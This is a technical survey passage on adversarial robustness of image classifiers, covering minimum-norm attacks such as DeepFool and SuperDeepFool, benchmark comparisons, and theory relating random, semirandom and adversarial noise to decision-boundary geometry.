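SuperDeepFool, a revision of DeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes and finds the perpendicular to the boundary at that point. It then keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along this perpendicular. If the perturbation and the perpendicular are 60 degrees apart, this halves the perturbation's length. If the shortened perturbation no longer changes the label, DeepFool resumes from the new point and the cycle repeats. On ResNet-18, this raised the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to 0.72, where 1 would mean they were aligned.

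Other researchers had already developed stronger searches. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 method keeps the 2013 idea of minimising a weighted sum, but replaces the training loss with a gap between scores. It is slow because it has to try many weightings. Croce and Hein's FAB (2020) approximates the boundary by a flat surface, as DeepFool does. It also pulls each new point back towards the original image, and it needs no weighting. DDN takes steps of controlled length and projects the result onto a ball around the image.

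Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these methods on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10 and on two versions of ResNet-50 for ImageNet, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially. The table gives median l2 distances, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
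|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.10 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |

DeepFool's medians are about three times SuperDeepFool's on the ordinary networks, but only 1.7 times on the adversarially trained one. This uneven error distorts comparisons between networks. Adversarial training made ResNet-50 about four times as robust by DeepFool's measure, but about nine times as robust by SuperDeepFool's.

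The error can also completely hide a difference between two networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on SuperDeepFool's perturbations and compared it with an earlier network trained on DDN's. FMN, an extension of DDN to other norms, gave a median distance of 1.43 for both networks, while SuperDeepFool gave 1.01 for the new one and 0.73 for the earlier one.

### Exact distances for small networks

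In principle, we can compute the exact distance for a network whose units output either their weighted sum or zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the class scores are affine functions of the image, and the images that produce the pattern form a region with flat sides. Finding the point in that region nearest to the original image where another class's score equals the predicted class's score is a standard optimisation problem with a guaranteed solution. The smallest distance over all the patterns is the exact pointwise robustness.

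The two-pixel classifier has one such unit and therefore two patterns. The distance is 1 with the unit off and 0.5 with it on, so the exact minimum is 0.5. But each additional unit can double the number of patterns. The fully connected digit network in the 2015 experiments had 650 hidden units, which would allow up to 2⁶⁵⁰ patterns if they were units of this kind.

Verification programs avoid checking most of the regions. A quick search such as DeepFool first gives an upper bound on the distance, so the program can ignore every region further away. The program can also calculate the range of values each unit can take within a given distance of the image, which often shows that a unit stays on or stays off within that distance. Even so, the worst-case running time grows exponentially, and exact verification is practical only for small networks.

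A cheaper option is to use the ranges alone. If they show that no rival can catch up within a distance of 0.3, then 0.3 is a lower bound, or certificate. Together with a perturbation of length 0.5 from a search, it places the true distance between 0.3 and 0.5. (Certificates for larger networks often rely on added noise.)

### From single distances to curves

Without exact distances, researchers can still compare searches with one another, often using a robustness–perturbation curve. For each size ε, the curve gives the robust accuracy, which is the proportion of images that the network labels correctly under every perturbation no larger than ε. At ε = 0, this equals ordinary accuracy. Running a minimum-norm search once on each image is enough to estimate the whole curve. The area under the curve is the average distance, if mislabelled images count as zero. Because each distance the search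 finds is an upper bound on the true distance, the estimated curve is never below the true one.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used these curves to compare 102 implementations of such searches, commonly called attacks. They allowed each attack at most 2,000 forward or backward passes through the network per image. For every image, they recorded the smallest distance that any attack found, and they drew the best curve from these distances. To score an attack, they drew a rectangle as high as the network's ordinary accuracy and as wide as the size of change at which the best curve reaches zero. The attack's optimality is the area within the rectangle above the attack's curve, divided by the area within the rectangle above the best curve.

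For example, suppose a network labels four images correctly and the best distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The rectangle has area 0.4, and the area under the best curve is the average distance, 0.25, which leaves 0.15 above it. An attack that overestimates every distance by 50 per cent returns 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.6. The area under its curve within the rectangle is 0.3125, which leaves 0.0875 above it. The attack's optimality is 0.0875/0.15, or 58 per cent.

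Under the l2 norm, DeepFool's average optimality on five CIFAR-10 networks was 40.6 per cent, while DDN's was 92.9 per cent. DeepFool's highest score was 67.2 per cent, on the one undefended network. It used far fewer passes than the limit. No attack reached 100 per cent, so even the best one missed shorter perturbations that others found.

The results also depended on the software. On ImageNet, one implementation of the APGD attack had an optimality of 95.9 per cent and another had 36.2 per cent. The two used different loss functions by default.

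### Defences that only defeat the search

DeepFool's worst result in AttackBench was on a network defended by k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the scores jump as the image changes, so the gradient is a poor guide to the boundary. DeepFool changed the label of every image, but its optimality was only 0.9 per cent. Its perturbations were typically longer than those the best attacks needed for even the hardest image. FAB relies on the same flat approximation, and its three implementations scored 1.2, 1.4 and 50 per cent, whereas one version of APGD reached 95.8 per cent. DeepFool or either of the two low-scoring versions of FAB, used alone, would have made this network look much more robust than it was.

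A strong method can fail in the same way. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested a digit network trained to be robust. The Carlini–Wagner attack, with settings from earlier work and 90,000 gradient computations per image, changed only 4.63 per cent of the labels. SuperDeepFool changed all of them with 52 computations per image, at a median distance of 1.37. ALMA, a slower method, also changed all of them and had a lower median of 1.26. DeepFool changed 93.4 per cent of the labels, but its median distance was 5.31.

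### Combining attacks

Each attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so taking the smallest result from several attacks can only tighten the estimate. The standard combination is AutoAttack, which tests whether any of a fixed set of four attacks changes an image's label within one chosen radius.

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues proposed combinations of minimum-norm attacks that estimate the whole curve. They started with seven methods, which they also ran from random starting points and towards particular rival classes. A greedy procedure divided a limited number of passes per image among these runs, always choosing the addition that improved the estimate most per pass. They used 17 robust networks to choose the combinations and tested the result on 13 others.

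Under the l2 norm, the combination with 12,000 passes did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 networks at AutoAttack's usual radius, and it reduced the estimated robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points. For one ImageNet network, the estimate fell from 20.3 to 15.5 per cent. Under the l-infinity norm, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 points. AutoAttack, the standard test, therefore still overestimates robustness, though usually by far less than DeepFool does.

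Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the new combinations are also limited, because all seven methods follow gradients. The methods may therefore still overestimate the robustness of networks whose gradients are hidden or distorted.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. If a new network's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established network's curve after 12,000, one can reject the new network at once, because further passes can only lower its curve. The new network would rank lower at 12,000 passes, but it could still be more robust, because the established network's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack could lower it.

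### The most robust networks in 2026

Scionis and colleagues applied their largest combination and AutoAttack to all 30 networks, most of them trained to resist perturbations. They took the networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and from the networks' original sources. Each network's robust accuracy on 1,000 test images is the lower of the two estimates, and the table shows the highest value in this pool.

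| Images | Norm and radius | Most robust network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Cui and colleagues; Wang and colleagues (equal) | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | 77.1% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 53.9% |
| ImageNet | l2, 3.0 | Singh and colleagues | 31.3% |

The pool includes only selected networks, so stronger ones may exist. For comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Ilyas and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of zero at an l2 radius of 0.5.

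The networks' ranking depends on the radius. Under the l2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places as the radius changed. Scionis and colleagues therefore also ranked the networks by the area under the whole curve. By that measure, a network by Gowal and colleagues is the most robust on CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, although its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 66.5 per cent, below the 67.8 per cent of the two leaders at that radius. On ImageNet, a network by Singh and colleagues ranks first by the same measure and norm, although it trails the leader at 4/255 by 0.1 points, or one image in 1,000.

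The ranking also depends on the norm. The network by Gowal and colleagues, which was trained only against l-infinity perturbations, is in the bottom half for CIFAR-10 under the l2 norm.

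## Random and semirandom noise: how the required change grows with dimension

All of these searches find both the direction and the length of the change. Ordinary noise, such as grain from a camera sensor, has no preferred direction. In Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 tests on digits, noise more than four times as strong as the adversarial perturbations still caused few errors. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) worked out how much stronger random noise should have to be than an adversarial perturbation to change a nonlinear classifier's label. They also analyzed cases between random and adversarial noise.

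In the semirandom regime, m random directions span a subspace S of dimension m, and an adversary picks the shortest vector rₛ in S that changes the label. Random noise is the case m = 1, in which the image moves forwards or backwards along a random line until its label changes.

### Flat boundaries

Suppose a flat boundary with weight vector w separates two classes, and the score at the image is g. The adversarial distance is then |g| / ‖w‖₂. A perturbation r from S must also satisfy |w·r| = |g|, but only part of w can help. Split w into a part wₛ that lies in S and a part perpendicular to S. The perpendicular part contributes nothing to w·r, so the problem is the same as before with wₛ in place of w. The solution is parallel to wₛ and has length |g| / ‖wₛ‖₂, and therefore

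‖rₛ‖₂ / ‖r*‖₂ = ‖w‖₂ / ‖wₛ‖₂.

It remains to find how much of w falls inside a random subspace. Rotating the whole space changes no lengths, so projecting a fixed unit vector onto a random m-dimensional subspace is equivalent to projecting a random unit vector onto the first m coordinates. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. By symmetry each square averages 1/d, so m of them average m/d. A random subspace thus keeps about a fraction m/d of the squared length of w, and

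‖rₛ‖₂ ≈ √(d/m) ‖r*‖₂.

For a colour image with d = 150,528, the factor is 388 when m = 1, 123 when m = 10, and 10 when m is 1 per cent of d. DeepFool's average perturbation for CaffeNet was 0.27 per cent of the image's length. Multiplying by these factors gives 105, 33 and 2.7 per cent. Random noise would therefore have to be about as strong as the image itself, whereas an adversary confined to a random subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions would still need only a faint change. Fawzi and colleagues describe such semirandom noise as overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial, and conclude that a classifier highly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations is also vulnerable to this noise.

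Every perturbation that just reaches a flat boundary has r* as its component along w. The rest of the perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and brings the image no closer to it. When m is 1 per cent of d, rₛ makes an angle of about 84 degrees with r*, so it is nearly parallel to the boundary. Perturbations from two independently drawn subspaces of this size are almost perpendicular to each other, with a cosine of about 0.01. An image close to the boundary therefore has a great many small perturbations that change its label and barely resemble one another, as Fawzi and colleagues stress in their 2017 review.

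### The bounds for affine classifiers

The fraction m/d is an average, and a particular subspace may contain more or less of w. Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper limits the deviation. For an affine classifier with L classes and any δ > 0,

√ζ₁ √(d/m) ‖r*‖₂ ≤ ‖rₛ‖₂ ≤ √ζ₂ √(d/m) ‖r*‖₂

with probability greater than 1 − 2(L + 1)δ, where

ζ₁ = 1 / (1 + 2√(ln(1/δ)/m) + 2 ln(1/δ)/m)

ζ₂ = 1 / max(δ^(2/m)/e, 1 − √(2(1 − δ^(2/m)))).

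Both constants depend on m and δ but not on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. With δ = 0.05, they lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250. They come from a standard bound on the length of a random projection, which applies to one rival class at a time. The proof then uses a union bound, adding up the failure probabilities of all the classes, which is why L appears in the probability.

Because of the union bound, the guarantee weakens as the number of classes grows. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the stated probability would be negative with δ = 0.05, and a 90 per cent guarantee requires δ to be about 0.00005. For a single rival class, the proof gives a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, so δ = 0.05 is enough. The table shows the resulting 90 per cent ranges of ‖rₛ‖₂ / ‖r*‖₂ for d = 150,528.

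| m | √(d/m) | One rival class | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 388 | 120 to 12,800 | 75 to 12.8 million |
| 10 | 123 | 75 to 273 | 55 to 545 |
| 1,505 (1% of d) | 10 | 9.6 to 10.5 | 9.2 to 10.9 |

The number of classes hardly matters for large subspaces, but it makes the upper bound useless for a single random line. Much of this loss is avoidable. Reaching any one rival class changes the label, so the upper bound only has to hold for the nearest rival, while the lower bound has to hold for all of them. Giving half of the permitted failure probability to the upper bound and spreading the other half over the rivals for the lower bound shrinks the range for m = 1 and 1,000 classes to between 75 and 12,800.

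### One random line

Even the range of 120 to 12,800 for one rival looks wide, but most of the width is real. When m = 1, the ratio ‖wₛ‖₂ / ‖w‖₂ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the random direction and w. In high dimensions, √d times the cosine behaves almost exactly like a standard normal variable Z, so

‖rₛ‖₂ / ‖r*‖₂ ≈ √d / |Z|.

The median of |Z| is 0.674, so the median ratio is 1.48√d, or about 575 for these images. For the middle 90 per cent of directions, the ratio is between 198 and 6,190.

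With one rival class, the mean ratio is infinite because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far from the image. For large t, the probability that the ratio exceeds t√d is about 0.8/t, which falls too slowly for the mean to converge. A median or another quantile is therefore a better summary. The mean becomes finite when m is 2 or more. It is also finite when the image has two rival classes whose boundaries are not parallel, because a line almost parallel to one boundary usually meets the other much sooner. Pixel values have a limited range, so the largest of these perturbations would not produce a valid image.

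In 2015, Fawzi and colleagues proved that robustness to uniform random noise grows as √d for linear classifiers. They fixed a probability ε below 1/12 and asked how strong the noise must be to change the label with that probability. The ratio of this noise level to the adversarial robustness is at least √d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and at most a constant times √d. For example, in their classifier that sorts striped images by brightness, with 25 pixels and a = 0.02, each image is 0.1 from the boundary, but the median distance along a random line is about 0.72. A linear classifier can therefore be robust to random noise even when its two classes have nearly the same mean image.

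### When the boundary curves

A random perturbation extends hundreds of times as far as r*, mostly parallel to the nearby boundary, and a boundary that looks flat close to the image may bend considerably over that distance. To account for this bending, Fawzi and colleagues measured curvature with balls. For each point p on the boundary between two classes, they considered the largest ball that fits entirely inside one class's region and touches the boundary at p, did the same on the other side, and kept the smaller radius. The curvature κ is one over the smallest such radius over all points p.

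A flat boundary has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit on both sides. A sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. The definition is deliberately global, so κ is also large when two flat sheets of boundary run so close together that only small balls fit between them.

Each boundary in this definition is defined by two classes alone. The full classifier's boundary has sharp corners wherever three classes meet, even when all the scores are affine, so its κ would be infinite.

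Curvature changes how far an image must move in a given direction to reach the boundary. Suppose the image is at distance 1 from the boundary and moves in a direction in which a flat boundary would be 10.05 away. If the boundary is instead a sphere of radius 1,000 that curves away from the image, the distance rises to 10.6. If the sphere curves around the image, the distance falls to 9.6. If the sphere curves away and its radius is below about 200, moving in this direction never reaches it.

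A boundary with curvature κ bends by roughly κt²/2 over a sideways distance t. For semirandom noise, t is about √(d/m) ‖r*‖₂, so the bend is about κ‖r*‖₂² d/(2m). The flat approximation is good only if the bend is small compared with ‖r*‖₂, which requires κ‖r*‖₂ to be small compared with m/d.

Theorem 2 makes this precise for the image's class and one rival, k. Let rᵏ be the smallest perturbation that reaches the rival's region, and rₛᵏ the smallest one within S. Define

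c = ζ₂ κ ‖rᵏ‖₂ d/m.

If c is at most 0.2, then with probability greater than 1 − 4δ,

(1 − 0.625c) √ζ₁ √(d/m) ≤ ‖rₛᵏ‖₂ / ‖rᵏ‖₂ ≤ (1 + 2.25c) √ζ₂ √(d/m).

When κ = 0, this reduces to the affine bounds. The proof traps the boundary between two balls:

1. Let x* be the boundary point nearest to the image, and replace the boundary by its tangent plane at x*. Theorem 1 gives the distance to this plane within S.
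2. For the upper bound, place a ball of radius 1/κ in the rival's region so that it touches the boundary at x*. A perturbation that enters this ball has certainly changed the label, so the true distance is no greater than the distance to the ball.
3. For the lower bound, place a ball of the same radius on the image's own side, again touching at x*. The image lies inside this ball, and its label cannot change until it leaves.
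4. Compare each sphere with the tangent plane in a two-dimensional slice. In a direction at angle θ to rᵏ, the distance to the sphere is at most 2.25 κ‖rᵏ‖₂ tan²θ longer than the distance to the plane, as a proportion, or 0.625 κ‖rᵏ‖₂ tan²θ shorter. Theorem 1 limits tan²θ to ζ₂ d/m, which turns these terms into 2.25c and 0.625c.

The condition c ≤ 0.2 ensures in step 4 that the line actually meets the rival's ball.

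Corollary 1 covers classifiers with L classes. A rival whose boundary is very far away would violate the curvature condition simply because ‖rᵏ‖₂ is large. Such a rival is also irrelevant, since restricting the search to S can only lengthen the perturbation needed to reach it. Fawzi and colleagues therefore exclude every class for which ‖rᵏ‖₂ is at least 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m) ‖r*‖₂. If the remaining classes satisfy the condition, then

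0.875 √ζ₁ √(d/m) ‖r*‖₂ ≤ ‖rₛ‖₂ ≤ 1.45 √ζ₂ √(d/m) ‖r*‖₂

with probability greater than 1 − 4(L + 2)δ. The new constants are the curvature factors at c = 0.2, since 1 − 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.875 and 1 + 2.25 × 0.2 = 1.45.

### Measurements on trained networks

To test the law, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 random test images per network and drew a new random subspace for each image. They computed both perturbations with a method similar to DeepFool and multiplied the ratio ‖rₛ‖₂ / ‖r*‖₂ by √(m/d). If the law holds exactly, the result is 1. The table gives the average and standard deviation for each subspace dimension.

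| m/d | LeNet, digits | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
| 1/16 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.02 ± 0.03 |
| 1/36 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.02 ± 0.05 |
| 1/64 | 1.01 ± 0.26 | 1.06 ± 0.14 | 1.03 ± 0.05 | 1.03 ± 0.06 |
| 1/100 | 1.05 ± 0.34 | 1.10 ± 0.19 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

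All the averages are between 1.00 and 1.10, which is remarkably close for a formula with no adjustable constant.

For digits, m/d = 1/100 means a subspace of only about 8 dimensions. With a flat boundary and one rival class, the random draw of the subspace alone would produce an average of 1.11 and a standard deviation of 0.32. It can therefore account for practically all of the spread in the table. On ImageNet, the same fraction means about 1,505 dimensions, and the draw would produce a standard deviation of only 0.02. The measured standard deviations are three to four times as large, so something else must vary from photograph to photograph, such as the curvature, the number of nearby rival classes or the error of the search.

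Search error could also affect the averages, since DeepFool can overestimate distances by a factor of three. If the search overestimated ‖r*‖₂ and ‖rₛ‖₂ by the same proportion, the error cancels in their ratio. If it overestimated by a larger proportion in the full space than in the subspace, the true ratios are higher than those in the table.

The smallest subspace in the table has a hundredth of the full number of dimensions, so the table does not test purely random noise. For that case, Fawzi and colleagues show one photograph of a cauliflower, which the VGG-F network labels "artichoke" after any of three perturbations. The random noise is plainly visible, the semirandom perturbation with m = 10 is much fainter, and the adversarial one is fainter still. This agrees with the predicted factors of roughly 400, 120 and 1, but one image cannot establish the law, because the required change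 varies widely from one random line to the next.

They also hid a message in a photograph. The subspace consisted of all combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" (the conference, its location and the year) at random positions and sizes. Its dimension was about d/228, so the law predicts a perturbation about √228, or 15, times as long as r*. The smallest combination that changed the label changed it from "potflower" to "pineapple", and the altered photograph looked the same as the original. The words do not form a random subspace, as the paper acknowledges, but the example suggests that the law may hold approximately for subspaces with similar statistics.

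### How strict the curvature condition is

Fawzi and colleagues inferred from the good agreement that these networks' boundaries have little curvature. This is reasonable, but the theorem's condition is far stricter than the data can confirm, and it becomes stricter as m/d falls. The next table gives the smallest ball radius that Theorem 2 allows on ImageNet, as a multiple of the distance to the boundary, for one rival and δ = 0.05.

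| m | Smallest permitted radius, in units of ‖rᵏ‖₂ |
|---|---|
| 1,505 | about 550 |
| 150 | about 7,000 |
| 10 | about 370,000 |
| 1 | about 820 million |

For a single random line, the theorem therefore covers only boundaries that are effectively flat. This is partly because ζ₂ is over 1,000 when m = 1, since the proof must allow for lines almost parallel to the boundary. A typical line needs only a radius that is large compared with d‖rᵏ‖₂, which is a much weaker condition.

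Fawzi and colleagues did not measure κ for these networks because they considered it too difficult to estimate in high dimensions. Instead, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, each containing an image, its adversarial perturbation and one random direction. The VGG-F slice extended from 100 times ‖r*‖₂ on one side of the image to 150 times on the other, and the boundary was nearly straight over this whole distance except at junctions between classes. The digit network's boundary looked more curved, but its plot covered a much shorter distance. When Fawzi and colleagues used the curvature of the VGG-F slice in place of κ, the condition held at m = d/1,000, which is about 150 dimensions.

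This substitution is generous, because κ is a worst case over all points and directions. If the boundary bends sharply in only a few directions, a slice through one random direction will usually miss them, and later measurements did find such directions. The law can still hold when they exist, because a random perturbation has only a small component along any given direction. Its success in the experiments is therefore evidence that boundaries are flat in typical directions, not that κ is small.

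Theorem 2 also assumes a smooth boundary, but VGG-19, like many networks, has a boundary made of flat pieces joined at angles. No ball fits into the sharp side of such a crease, so κ is infinite. Strictly speaking, the theorem therefore does not apply to VGG-19, even though the network's results match its prediction to within 4 per cent.

### Other shapes of noise

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) drop the smoothness assumption and extend the law to other kinds of noise. They draw the noise uniformly from the unit ball of an ℓ_p norm (the p-th root of the sum of the absolute entries raised to the power p) and then scale it up. The noise is sparse when p = 1, like salt-and-pepper specks, and when p = ∞ every pixel changes independently by up to a fixed amount. They define robustness as the smallest scale at which the label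 changes with probability ε. Using this quantile avoids the infinite mean.

For an affine classifier with two classes, the ratio of this robustness to the adversarial distance in the same norm is within constant factors of

d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The constants depend only on ε, provided ε is small enough. The expression is √d when p = 2 and ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂ when p = ∞. The second value arises because an adversary who may shift every pixel by α can match the signs of the shifts to those of the weights, changing the score by α‖w‖₁. Independent random shifts of up to α largely cancel, and typically change the score by about α‖w‖₂/√3.

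The ratio now depends on the weights. If they all have the same size, as in the brightness classifier for the stripes, the ratio is again √d. If the classifier uses only one pixel, the ratio is 1, because there are no effects from other pixels to cancel out, and the adversary has hardly any advantage over random noise. If the weights point in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.80√d when p = ∞ and about √(2d ln d) when p = 1. For a colour image of 150,528 dimensions, these ratios are roughly 310 and 1,900.

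For nonlinear classifiers, Franceschi and colleagues require the boundary near the image to lie between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D from the image, where D is the distance to the nearest boundary point. The bounds widen by the same two factors. The condition allows creases in the boundary and applies only around the image, but that region must extend as far as the noise travels, which is hundreds of times D on ImageNet. The results still hold if the condition is met only with high probability.

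In the experiments, they replaced the unknown norms of the weights with the values for a random direction, which left one constant to fit. They fitted it on a linear classifier that separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then used the same value, 0.72, to predict how much noise VGG-19 would tolerate on 200 ImageNet photographs. The predictions were close for every p they tried. This is a more demanding test than fitting the constant to VGG-19, because the constant came from a different classifier and different images.

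The theory also explains why networks tolerate coarse image compression. Rounding brightness to a few levels adds an error that is roughly uniform within half a step, which corresponds to p = ∞. If an adversary could change a photograph's label by shifting each pixel by 0.1 on the 0–255 brightness scale, the formula predicts that the label will usually stay the same when brightness is rounded to levels about 32 apart. This leaves eight levels, which take three bits to store. On 8,000 ImageNet photographs, the predicted number of bits was close to the number needed to preserve VGG-19's label, and three bits were enough for most images.

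For Gaussian noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, the factor is ‖w‖₂ / ‖√Σ w‖₂. This equals √d when the noise is equally strong in every direction, and is about √d for uneven noise if w is unrelated to the directions in which the noise is strong. Franceschi and colleagues tested this by adding noise only to nearly white pixels in 30,000 photographs. With ε = 15 per cent, most ratios for VGG-19 fell within the predicted range of ½√d to 2√d, but some images with many white pixels exceeded it. They suggested that the prediction's assumption fails for these images because white pixels often belong to the background, which makes their positions related to the boundary's direction. A classifier that largely ignores the background would tolerate more noise there.

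### Later tests, and subspaces that are not random

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) independently tested the subspace law in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They used a newer network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, along with smaller networks for digits and CIFAR-10. They fixed a limit on the size of the perturbation and recorded how often an attack within a random subspace led to a wrong label, rather than searching for the smallest perturbation. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps along the gradient and pulls the result back within the limit. On ImageNet they used 10,000 images and drew a new subspace for each.

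Under the l2 norm, each subspace dimension m had a separate success curve. Multiplying the size limit by √(m/d) made the curves almost identical. This matches the prediction of the 2016 law, this time for success rates and with a different attack. It also partly addresses the concern about DeepFool, although a gradient attack can have its own weaknesses.

Under the l-infinity norm, the curves matched when Godfrey and colleagues multiplied the limit by m/d, without the square root. The affine case again explains the difference. In the ImageNet experiments they plotted, each subspace was a random set of colour values in the image. An adversary who can shift m of these values by up to α can change the score by up to α times the sum of their absolute weights, which averages a fraction m/d of the full ‖w‖₁. With access to 1 per cent of the values, the adversary must therefore shift each one 100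 times as far as with access to all of them. The l2 norm of the change grows only tenfold, because the other 99 per cent of the values stay fixed.

Godfrey and colleagues used a linear classifier with two classes to derive a rule for any lp norm with p > 1. Success depends on the size limit multiplied by (m/d)^(1/q), with q defined as above. The rule held less well for p = 1. It was accurate on deep networks, which they regard as further support for the idea that adversarial examples arise from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions.

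The law can fail badly when the subspace is not random. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) restricts the search to patterns that vary slowly across the image. Keeping a fraction s of the frequencies along each side leaves a fraction s² of the dimensions, so the law predicts perturbations 1/s times as long as r*. But the Carlini–Wagner attack consistently found nearly optimal perturbations in these subspaces, until the range of frequencies became very small. In the flat case, this would mean that the boundary's normal has a much larger component in the low-frequency subspace than in a typical random subspace of the same dimension. The law therefore gives no guarantee against an adversary who can choose the subspace, even if its dimension is low.

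This result fixes only the ratio of the random distance to the adversarial distance, so it does not predict how adversarial robustness itself changes with image size. As d grows, the ratio can rise because the random distance lengthens, because the adversarial distance shrinks, or both. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, studied the adversarial distance by reducing high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, so that the content stayed the same while d varied. Across a range of network designs, including some built for robustness, the distortion needed for a given attack success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. They leave open whether this comes from how images are distributed in high-dimensional space or from the design of the networks.

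## Gaussian noise as a test and as a certificate

A noise test can add noise of a fixed strength to an image many times and count how often the label changes. This is simpler than following each random direction until it meets the boundary. When the boundary is flat, the count gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial perturbation.

### From an error rate to a distance

Suppose an image lies at distance D from a flat boundary, and a tester adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can bring the image closer to it. Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so this component is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The image crosses the boundary when the component exceeds D, which happens with probability

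Φ(−D/s).

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The number of pixels does not appear in the expression. An error rate μ below one half therefore determines the distance:

D = −s Φ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1 per cent gives D = 2.33s. For a colour image with d = 150,528, the noise vector has a length of about s√d, or 388s. This is about 167 times the length of the perturbation an adversary would need, consistent with the √d law.

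The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. If only one noisy copy in a million crosses the boundary, D is 4.75s. Reducing the errors by a factor of ten thousand has only doubled the distance, and the noise is still 82 times as long as the adversarial perturbation.

### Noise errors in trained networks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this relation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to argue that adversarial examples are unsurprising. Networks mislabel some noisy images. If their boundaries are roughly flat, the observed error rates imply that other errors lie very close to the clean image, so adversarial examples can be explained without assuming that the boundary has strange properties.

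Researchers tested whether a network's errors under Gaussian noise predict the distance to its nearest error. They used three CIFAR-10 networks (trained ordinarily, adversarially and on noisy images) and two versions of the ImageNet network Inception v3, one of them trained on noisy images. For each test image, they found the noise level s at which the network mislabelled 1 per cent of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. If the decision boundary were flat, the distance to that error would be 2.33s, and most images came close to this. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted.

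The agreement is less precise than it looks. The search gives only upper bounds, it stopped at an l2 distance of 1, and each plotted point is the median of 50 images. Single images can be far from the line. For one photograph of a panda, noise with s = 0.08 changed the label to "miniature poodle" in 0.1 per cent of copies, which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found an error at 0.189, but an attack allowed to end in any class found one at 0.024, where the label became "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, 38 per cent of the noisy copies would have received that label. The error rate for one rival class is therefore a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any class.

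Ford and colleagues advised anyone who proposes a defence to report its accuracy under noise and other corruptions, which is far easier to measure than the distance to the nearest error. They applied this test to several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression, reduced bit depth and random resizing. Other researchers had already shown that these defences only defeat gradient-based searches. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so the test would have given an early warning.

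Eliminating the noise errors is hard. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of s = 0.15 labelled 99.9 per cent of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images.

### When the boundary is not flat

The relation can fail badly when the boundary is not flat. Suppose a classifier errs only when ten particular pixel values all rise by more than 0.1s. Each does so with probability 0.46, so all ten do so with probability 0.46¹⁰, or 0.04 per cent. A flat boundary with this error rate would be 3.3s away, but the corner of this error region is only 0.1s × √10 = 0.32s away.

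Now suppose the correctly labelled region is a ball of radius 389.6s centred on the image, again with 150,528 dimensions. The lengths of the noise vectors cluster tightly around 388s, and about 1 per cent of them exceed the ball's radius. The flat formula predicts an error at a distance of 2.33s, but the nearest error is 389.6s away.

Without some knowledge of the boundary's shape, a noise error rate therefore gives no lower or upper bound on a clean image's adversarial distance. Ford and colleagues also cite an isoperimetric theorem that holds for every shape, but it limits only the distance from a typical noisy copy to an error, not from the clean image. In the ball example, a typical noisy copy is only about 1.6s from an error.

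They found one exception, an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits that was more robust to small perturbations but no better under noise. They attribute this to a boundary that is far from flat.

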